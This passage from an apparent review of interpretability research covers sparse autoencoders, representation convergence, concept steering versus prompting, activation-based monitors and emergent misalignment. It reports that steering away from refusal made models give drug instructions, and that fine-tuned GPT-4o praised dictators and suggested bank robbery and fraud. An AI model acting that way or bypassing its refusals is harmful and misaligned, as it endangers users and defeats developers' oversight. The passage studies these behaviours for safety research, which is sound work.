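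Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature. The shared region is also large. Its effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the whole space, compared with 80 per cent for stable features, and any two regions of that size overlap considerably. But if the explanation is right, a researcher who wants to change such a concept should work with the region rather than a single feature from one run.

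### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by having a language model describe each feature and then testing whether the description predicts when the feature is active. Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that features from an untrained transformer with random weights can also get plausible descriptions. This network has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the input, so a feature can, for example, respond to a particular word.

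Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained copy of GPT-2. The descriptions of some features again scored highly, but few of these features reappeared across seeds, and most features were unstable. Stability, unlike description quality, distinguished the trained network from the untrained one. A convincing label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the concept.

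### Concepts that curve

The circle formed by the days of the week, which counts against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, also appears in sparse autoencoders. Leask and colleagues cite work that found a group of GPT-2 features whose combined activity traces this circle. If Monday is at (1,0) and each later day is 51.4 degrees further around, a probe pointing at Monday gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, 0.62. No single direction therefore shows which day it is.

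An autoencoder can describe this circle in several ways. It could use seven features, one for each day, or four features pointing up, down, left and right, with at most two active at once. Both reconstruct every day exactly, but the seven separate features don't show that the days form a cycle. For something continuous, such as the time of day, no finite list has a feature for every value, so different runs may place their features at different points. Paulo and Belrose suggest that runs with different seeds may find different ways of making a curved concept linear. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of features. If they are right, we should expect seeds to disagree even when the concept itself is stable.

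Steering along one feature also fails when concepts lie on a circle, as the days of the week do. If Monday is at (1, 0), Wednesday is at about (−0.22, 0.97). Adding the Wednesday direction to Monday gives (0.78, 0.97), which is at Tuesday's angle but outside the circle. Adding five times as much gives (−0.11, 4.87), which still falls short of Wednesday's angle and is nearly five times too far from the center. The right operation is a rotation, which moves every day forward by the same number of steps and keeps it on the circle. This doesn't rule out steering along straight lines for other concepts, but the refusal cones with up to five dimensions show that even a concept that looks like one direction may occupy more than one dimension.

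### Detecting harmful intent

Features could be useful even if they are not a model's own units. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by using features to detect harmful requests. They reasoned that a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely than an ordinary probe to rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar requests.

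The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples from different sources tested performance on new kinds of request. Some harmful requests included text designed to get past a model's refusals, and the test used wordings that were not in the training set. Other examples contained harmful text but asked for something innocent. For example, the user might ask for a word count of the text in training and for the text in capital letters in the test.

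- An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of request.
- A detector using a single feature could not even fit the training examples.
- A detector using about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds.
- Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These probes did significantly worse on new kinds of request than probes trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost relevant information. Gemma may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many other concepts, or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction, and changing it altered models' answers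 about harm. This favours the second explanation, although they studied different models.

Other researchers had similar trouble. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that detectors built from features sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a stronger method for comparison. Autoencoders had also produced negative results in removing knowledge from models and, in the AxBench comparison, in steering them. As a result, DeepMind's team made autoencoder research a lower priority, but expected autoencoders to remain useful for some tasks and saw promise in Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer design that substantially reduces absorption.

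The same experiment also showed that autoencoder features can help find flaws in data. By looking at which features separated harmful from harmless examples, Smith and colleagues discovered that the two groups differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. They corrected the data before comparing the detectors, which may have helped the linear probe, since it could otherwise have learned the same accidental differences. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders may be a poor choice for acting on a concept one can already name, but are good at finding concepts one did not know to look for. A developer could search the list of features for a candidate, such as the misaligned-persona feature that OpenAI found in one of its models, and then collect examples and train an ordinary probe to detect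 it.

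## Whether separately trained networks form the same concepts

Two sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same model. Another test of stability is to compare separately trained models. If a concept like "tree" reflects how the world is organised, networks with different designs and training data should all form it, and a developer could expect to find it again in the next model. If it comes from chance details of one training run, developers would have to search for concepts again in each new model.

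### Two hypotheses about convergence

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has argued since about 2020 for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which starts from the fact that most details of a physical system don't matter at a distance. For example, the air in a room contains a vast number of molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure are nearly always enough to predict how the room will affect the one next door. Wentworth argues that most systems have short summaries like these, that the summaries are largely the concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of learning systems will end up using roughly the same ones. If he is right, a trained network should contain something close to the human concept of a tree without anyone building it in. It is less clear whether the hypothesis extends to honesty, because honesty has no obvious physical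 summary like temperature.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that trained networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and presents measurements as evidence. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with pictures and texts as shadows of the same world.

Two networks' activations can't be compared number by number, because each network has its own coordinate system and the lists may differ in length. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network places close together. For every input, they list the k inputs with the most similar activations in one network, do the same in the other, and count the overlap:

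alignment = average over all inputs of (neighbours on both lists / k)

They use k = 10, so a photo of a beach scores 0.3 if its two lists have three photos in common. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01.

They applied this measure to 78 vision models, grouped by how many of 19 image tasks each could do well. The more capable the models in a group, the more alike their neighbour lists were. However, more than half of the 78 were small networks of the same design trained on various realistic and synthetic image collections, so unusual training data may explain some of the variety among weak models.

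Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 Wikipedia images and the language models the matching captions. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the score, so part of the gap comes from what captions leave out.

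They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occurred together from observations that didn't. In the ideal case, such a network represents observations a and b so that

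f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a,b) is the probability that they occur together. If beaches and boats each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, and both appear in 4 per cent, they occur together four times as often as chance would predict, and the logarithm is 1.39. If pictures and words both record every event exactly, the picture of a beach and the word "beach" have the same probabilities, so both networks end up with the same products. Real captions and pictures don't meet this condition. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", to use an example from the paper.

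### Correcting the measure

Other researchers have reported convergence using global measures, which compare similarities between all pairs of inputs, not just close neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

One reason is width, the number of entries in an activation. A popular global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives two unrelated sets of random numbers a score of about

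d / (d + n)

where d is the width and n the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, noise of width 512 scores 0.33 and noise of width 4,096 scores 0.80. Real activations are less evenly spread than noise, so their baseline is lower, but it also rises with width. The other reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper networks offer more chances of a lucky match.

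To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data so that each image is paired with the wrong caption, then repeat the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. They take as a threshold the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceed, and rescale the real score:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

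Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of images and captions with 204 pairs of models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the global trend largely disappears, although 0.45 is still a positive correlation. More capable networks agree more on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are.

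The main result of Huh and colleagues therefore still holds, because they used the neighbour measure after seeing only a weak trend with CKA. Their claim about a single shared model of reality has less support. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are supposed to converge to.

Even a perfect score would not determine what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If an internal state responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it might mean "horse" or "horse or cow on a dark night". Similarly, two networks could share a state that responds to both deception and fiction, but that would not make it a concept of deception.

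### Features across language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared features instead of inputs. They expected individual features to differ between models but their overall arrangement to be similar. To test this, they ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. They then checked whether features that lie close together in one model have partners that lie close together in the other.

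Lan and colleagues found that the middle layers of several pairs of models were much more similar than random pairings of features would make them. However, before scoring, they discarded feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, and pairs whose most strongly activating tokens shared no keyword. Removing the punctuation and spacing pairs raised the scores significantly. The result therefore applies to features that have a recognisable counterpart, and doesn't show how many do. The paired models were also closely related, such as the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights.

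Some evidence suggests that less closely related models share structure. Lan and colleagues cite work that found features for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Huh and colleagues describe "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. They also review experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one vision model to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection, and the combined model still worked. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the later layers could use what the other network's early layers had computed.

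### Two networks that draw the same skull

Huh and colleagues cite a theoretical result that networks with similar outputs also have similar internal activations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents a pair of networks whose outputs match but whose internals look very different.

Each network draws a single picture of a skull. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every position produces the picture. A neuron's responses at every position also form a picture, so one can see everything each neuron does.

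One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and visitors chose the ones they liked. An algorithm then produced the next generation by making random changes to the networks that drew the chosen pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections. There was no target picture. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt this evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layout new random weights and trained it until it drew the same skull, using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error.

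In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the neurons produce only 24 distinct pictures. The trained network contains a patchwork of fine patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull, and the left and right sides of these patterns don't match until the output layer.

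The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes an eye wink, while the rest of the skull stays intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry. The researchers found the same contrast in networks that draw a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained one, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem.

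Two networks can produce the same output but represent it differently. Suppose one network computes each point's distance from the vertical midline, |x|, and draws an eye wherever |x| = 0.4. Changing 0.4 to 0.5 moves both eyes outwards. Another network stores the eye positions separately, as x = −0.4 and x = 0.4. It draws the same face, but changing either number moves only one eye.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. The evolved network comes close to the opposite, a unified factored representation. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations, possibly in large language models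 too.

The trained network may still have the same concepts, but along directions spread over many neurons. When Kumar and colleagues redrew its activations along their principal components, they looked only slightly more orderly. When they changed weights along random directions, the evolved skull again changed sensibly while the trained one became distorted. But steering uses a direction chosen to match a concept, and testing random directions doesn't rule out that one exists for, say, the width of the mouth.

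The comparison also favours the evolved network. Picbreeder's visitors chose among randomly altered copies, so a network whose picture was ruined by any weight change would have produced few attractive copies. Their choices therefore selected for networks that still produce good pictures when weights change, which is what the weight changes test. The other network was trained by gradient descent to reproduce a single fixed picture, which doesn't show how the image could vary, for example that a mouth can open.

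### From the skull to large models

Kumar and colleagues compare the skull to a language model's entire behaviour, not a single answer, because the picture covers every possible input. Their direct evidence about large models is limited. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but always gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, ChatGPT's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These failures suggest that the models have disconnected versions of the same skill, but a handful of prompts can't rule out other explanations.

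GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that correct output does not prove the underlying concept is unified, since the network trained to draw a skull also produces a perfect image. They acknowledge that training on many examples might unify a fractured concept, and they suggest testing this by training a network on many skulls. Language models also differ from the skull networks in design. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, which forces it to reuse some computations.

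Kumar and colleagues also cite the Othello network's many local rules as a sign of fracture, but researchers could still edit its record of the board one square at a time.

If fracture turns out to be common, different training might reduce it. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an extra term in the training loss that encourages the regular patterns found in Picbreeder networks.

### Similar distances, shared concepts and independent control

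The claim that networks converge can mean that they treat the same inputs as similar to one another, that they contain the same individual concepts, or that researchers can change each of those concepts without disturbing the others.

If all distances between inputs were the same in two networks, one set of activations would be a rotated or mirrored copy of the other, and the same transformation would convert a steering direction from one network to the other. Having the same nearest neighbours is a much weaker condition. Suppose one network places "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" at equal steps along a straight line, and another places them around a semicircle, at (1,0), (0.5,0.87), (−0.5,0.87) and (−1,0). Each word has the same two nearest neighbours in both networks, so the alignment score with k = 2 is 1, the maximum. The step from "cold" to "cool" also leads from "warm" to "hot" on the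 line, but on the semicircle it leads from "warm" to (−1,1.73), far from "hot".

Whether networks share individual concepts is a separate question from whether they share a representational space. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) distinguishes the assumption that networks share a space, up to some transformation, from the assumption that this space is made of sparse concepts. Matched features and Rosetta neurons are evidence that networks share some concepts, but not that they share all of them.

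Neither kind of agreement guarantees independent control. The two skull networks give the same output for every pixel, so any similarity measure applied to their output layers would show perfect alignment, but changing a weight affects them very differently. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a gap between representations that are equivalent under observation and those that are equivalent under intervention.

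To control a model, a developer needs concepts that can be changed independently in that model. Other models don't have to share these concepts, because developers can search for a direction in each model separately, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal in 13 models. Shared concepts would make the search easier and give some reason to expect that a future model will have them too. But developers can't tell from a similarity score whether an intervention changes only the intended concept, so they would still have to test its side effects on every new model.

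## Steering by concept compared with prompts and simpler methods

A developer who wants a chat model to bring up baseball in its answers can ask for that in the prompt, or fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the behaviour. Steering along a concept direction needs to be compared with both methods. Experiments like the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature show that steering can change what a model writes, but not whether a good prompt would have worked better.

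### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering by concept with prompting and simpler methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, at two layers in each model. For each layer, the researchers sampled 500 concepts from a public list of descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 passages expressing each concept, and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model served as examples without the concept.

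The first task was to detect the concept in new passages. Some of these used a related word in a different sense, as a passage about a lender would for the concept of a river bank. The second task was steering. For each concept, the model answered ten everyday instructions while the researchers steered it at 14 different strengths. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

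score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is also 0, so an answer that talks about a bridge but ignores the question scores 0. The researchers used half the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and the other half to score answers at that strength.

The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection uses the same ranking score as the comparison of lie detectors, so guessing gives 0.5. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before each question. LoReFT and LoRA are forms of fine-tuning that train a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and, when added to the activations, to make the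 model likely to write the example passages.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

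Full fine-tuning took a lot of compute, so its score covers only 20 concepts in the smaller model. Much of prompting's lead comes from the larger model, where it scored about 1.07, compared with about 0.7 in the smaller one. ReFT-r1 scored close to prompting in the smaller model but did no better in the larger one.

Methods that detect concepts well don't always steer well. The linear probe was almost the best detector but almost the worst steering method. The difference of means detected concepts equally well and steered more than twice as well, which agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found for truth. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled passages to pick the sparse autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

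Stronger steering also made every method worse at following instructions. At the earlier layers, even the concept score eventually fell as the strength increased, so increasing it could not make up for a poor direction.

Prompting benefits from Gemma's training to follow instructions, but a developer choosing between the two methods would get the same benefit. The comparison is less informative about cases where prompts are unreliable, such as when an attacker writes part of the prompt. The results also depend on the choice of concepts. The concept descriptions came from an automatic labelling system that tends to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the autoencoders' low score.

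Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on this last point. They labelled autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B with user tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature would be labelled "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, which they present as a departure from AxBench. But Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement.

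The way features and concepts were chosen may explain some of the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that scored low on a measure of influence over the output, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. AxBench sampled its concepts without checking whether any feature could steer them. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some features are good controls, but a developer who needs to control a particular concept may not find a feature for it.

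### The recursive feature machine

In February 2026, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues published a much more favourable result in *Science*. They found their directions with a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that repeatedly trains a predictor and checks which directions in the activations affect its predictions.

The predictor compares a new activation x with each training example z using a similarity function, for instance

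K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

Here L controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and M is a square table of numbers that says how much each direction counts towards the distance. At first, all directions count equally. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Fit a predictor of whether the concept is present, as a weighted sum of the similarities to the training examples.
2. At each example, compute the gradient g, a list saying how much the prediction would change if each entry of the activation rose slightly.
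3. Multiply every pair of entries in g to form a table, written ggᵀ, and average these tables over all examples.
4. Use the average as the new M.

After a few rounds, the concept direction is the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the predictions vary most.

Suppose three examples have gradients (2,0), (2,1) and (2,−1). The averaged table then has 4 and 0.67 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so in the next round a squared difference in the first coordinate counts six times as much as one in the second. The concept direction is (1,0). As with linear artificial tomography, labels determine which way along it corresponds to more of the concept. Unlike a linear probe, the predictor can fit a curved boundary between the two groups, but the method still produces a straight direction.

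The researchers looked for 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples of each class: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), experts (a medievalist), fondness for places (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace). For a concept such as "conspiracy theorist", the researchers used 100 related prompts and 100 unrelated ones. Finding a direction and steering along it took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on a single A100 graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

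The method worked on open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and the directions transferred from English to other languages, including Chinese and Hindi. It also improved some narrow skills, such as translating programs from Python to C++. Steering a model away from refusal made it give instructions for using cocaine. Newer and larger models were more steerable, but the researchers could not test closed models such as Claude because outsiders can't access their activations.

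These results don't contradict AxBench, because the tests differ. A mood or a persona can affect an entire answer to almost any question, which makes it easier to add than many of the concepts in AxBench. The researchers also used prompts to produce their examples. To find the direction for fear of marriage, they told the model to personify someone with that fear and comment on a general statement, then compared the activations with those for similar requests without the persona. The direction therefore captures something a prompt had already produced. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. Refusal is the clearest example, since a model may decline a request however the user words it.

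### Monitors compared with judges

The same researchers used their predictors to monitor models, combining the readings from all layers into one score. They used F1 scores to compare these detectors with language models that judged the text directly. On a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, the best combined detector for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.815, while the same model acting as a judge scored 0.575. GPT-4o scored only 0.127 as a judge, low enough to suggest that its instructions were poorly suited to the task.

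For toxic chat messages, the best detector for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.754 and GPT-4o scored 0.544, but a model designed for that dataset scored 0.772. For truthful and untruthful answers, the Llama detector scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o, 0.907 to 0.899. GPT-4o may have had an advantage there because earlier versions of it had written many of the answers.

The detectors had learned from labelled examples, unlike the general-purpose judges, and this extra information may explain part of the difference. The score of 0.754 came from ordinary linear regression, so much of the benefit seems to come from using activations at all, and less from the choice of algorithm. This fits AxBench, where simple methods also made excellent detectors.

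### One token can decide the result

How well a model can be steered also depends on where in the prompt the researcher looks for the direction. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, repeated the test of 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B. Radhakrishnan also co-wrote the *Science* study, so the correction comes from the same group.

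The formatting tokens between the user's request and the reply include an opening marker and a closing marker around the word "assistant". The *Science* study took its activations from the closing marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried other choices of token with the same algorithm and data. The table gives the percentage of concepts they could steer. For the last column, they chose the token at each layer with the highest attention to the part of the prompt that names the concept.

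| Class | Opening marker | Closing marker | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 10.3 | 72.7 |
| Places | 76.7 | 20.0 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 54.7 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 61.3 | 49.3 | 78.2 |

A researcher who had used only the closing marker might have concluded that the model had no usable concept for most fears. Using the token two positions earlier makes about three-quarters of them steerable. Choosing one of four candidate tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² combinations, or about 18 billion billion, which is too many to try.

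Most methods label each example 1 if the prompt names the concept and 0 if it does not, but naming a concept doesn't always activate it equally. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced these labels with the amount of attention to the words that name the concept. They also steered only the layers where this attention was higher than chance would explain. With these two changes and the earlier one, they could steer about 95 per cent of the 512 concepts.

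A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. The same sensitivity complicates the finding that newer and larger models are more steerable, since a fixed choice of token may suit some models better than others. It also limits what the 95 per cent means for safety. A developer can check whether a model sounds afraid of buttons and adjust the method until it does, but it may be hard to tell whether an adjustment has worked for a concept like hidden deception.

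### Inputs that move the wrong way

A direction that works on average can still fail on individual inputs. If steering raises a score by 2 points on 70 per cent of questions and lowers it by 1 point on the rest, the average still rises by 1.1 points. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that the effects of steering vectors varied widely between inputs. For some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a large share of inputs. Some of the apparent success came from irrelevant biases, such as a preference for a particular answer letter. For several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made the vector fail.

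Those experiments used older models, but the problem persists. The reversal in Gemma after the conversation about chakras shows that a direction's effect can change even within a single conversation. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for the side effects of steering, found that success depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour, so a good result for one combination is a poor guide to another.

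Some models also resist steering. McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama 3.3 70B towards an irrelevant topic, such as body positions, while it answered a mathematics question. The model sometimes corrected itself and returned to the question while the steering was still on. The researchers link this to internal features that detect when an answer goes off topic. Such resistance could help a developer against an attacker who tampers with activations, but it could also weaken the developer's own steering. The experiments used only harmless topics, so it isn't clear whether the same mechanism would resist steering towards harmful answers.

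### Side effects and combined concepts

In their survey, Wehner and colleagues name three problems that tests of a single concept easily miss: preserving the model's general performance, steering reliably and handling several concepts together. AxBench measured the loss of general performance as a fall in instruction-following. *Mind the Coherence Gap* found a similar loss in a smaller test of an automatic feature-steering tool from the company Goodfire. The test covered ten steering goals and 30 prompts, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Steering with the tool lowered the coherence rating by about 0.6 points and produced less of the desired behaviour than prompting did. Combining the tool with a prompt worked better than using the tool alone.

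Steering can also cause specific problems without making a model less coherent overall. For example, *SteeringSafety* checks whether steering a model to hallucinate less also makes it more sycophantic or changes its moral judgements. An average score for general ability might not show either effect.

Combining concepts adds a geometric problem. Suppose two unit directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding 4 units of each raises the reading along either direction by

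4 + 4 × 0.5 = 6

so both end up stronger than intended. Adding 2.67 units of each would give the right readings, because 2.67 × 1.5 = 4. But this corrects only the readings at that layer. Later layers may still respond to the combination differently from how they respond to each concept alone.

Beaglehole and colleagues combined concepts, for instance by adding directions for a poetic style and for dishonest content at every layer. They contrast this with earlier methods that failed when adding several directions at the same layer. But a developer would usually also want to choose the strength of each concept. *Beyond Steering* (2025) describes this finer control as rarely addressed by existing methods and even harder with several concepts at once.

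### Pythia

AxBench measured the gap between reading and changing a concept in fully trained models. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a preprint from September, tracked that gap during training. It used Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 with saved copies from different stages of training. The study covered six models, with between 160 million and 12 billion weights, at eight stages from step 1,000 to step 143,000, for 48 combinations in total. Xun preregistered the study, fixing the measurements and the rules for interpreting them before collecting the main data.

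The tasks tested how well the models gave the right answer in controlled settings, for example when the prompt contained distracting cues or when the right answer conflicted with what the model had learned to expect. Xun measured three things:

- **Internal reading:** how well a linear probe could read the target from the residual stream.
- **Answers:** how well the model's own output distinguished the right answer.
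- **Steering:** how much the score of the right answer changed when Xun added the probe's direction to the activations at one layer.

For steering, the comparison was with random directions of the same length at the same place. If e is the average change in the answer score, then

z = (e − average random effect) / standard deviation of the random effects

and Xun counted a value between −2 and 2 as no measurable effect.

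At step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, the probe already had a ranking score of at least 0.99 in every model. The models' answers lagged far behind. The largest model's answers started at 0.524, close to chance, and passed 0.9 only at the last stage.

Steering had no measurable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering towards the right answer made it less likely. The only positive effect appeared in the largest model at step 8,000 (z = 2.49) and was gone by step 16,000. With 48 independent tests and no true effects, one would expect about two results beyond the limits by chance, so the positive one may well be noise. Xun agrees, but argues that four negative results close together in training are less likely to be due to chance.

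The target became more prominent inside the larger models. In the largest, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16. But steering by one unit changed the answer score by no more than 0.016 in any model. Xun concludes that the later layers make little use of this growing component, so the probe could be used to monitor the model but not to control it.

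Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. First, the measurement noise in the two largest models was greater than 0.016, so small effects would have been undetectable. Second, the size of a one-unit push relative to the activation changes between stages. In the largest model, one unit is about 26 times the typical size of the activation along that direction at step 1,000, but less than half of it at the end. However, Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, which counts against the push being too weak.

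If a probe can read the answer almost perfectly early on, while the model is still guessing, it may be picking up simple cues in the prompt rather than a concept the model has learned to use. That would still be a reason not to infer control from probe accuracy, but it would be weaker evidence about how concepts develop.

This is a single-author preprint that tested one simple intervention on older models. Repeating the test on two sizes of another model family, OLMo 2, gave weaker results in the same direction, which counted only as weak support under Xun's own rules. Xun acknowledges that the results do not apply to fine-tuning or to interventions trained to produce their effect.

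These results are therefore compatible with successful steering elsewhere. The probe direction also steered poorly in AxBench, where methods that found the concept in other ways did better. Many successful interventions act at several layers, as the edits to the Othello board did. Making a model boastful is also a different task from making it correctly answer a question it can't yet answer, which much of the Pythia grid required. Repeating the study with directions chosen for how well they steer, applied at several layers, would show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the probe.

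## Character traits and emergent misalignment

The moods and personas in the steering experiments came from prompts that told a model to play a part. Training can also change a model's character, sometimes unintentionally. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, praising dictators and recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

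The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites rates of 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. This result did not replicate when Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, a much smaller model. Training on insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, and training on the educational version produced 4.5 to 8.0 per cent.

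One explanation is that the original model already represents a malicious character, and that training strengthens this representation, making both bad code and bad answers more likely. If so, a developer could monitor the representation or weaken it. Alternatively, training might change many separate behaviors that have no common cause.

### A feature for a toxic character

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so the training probably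 drew on something the model already represented. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while making no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

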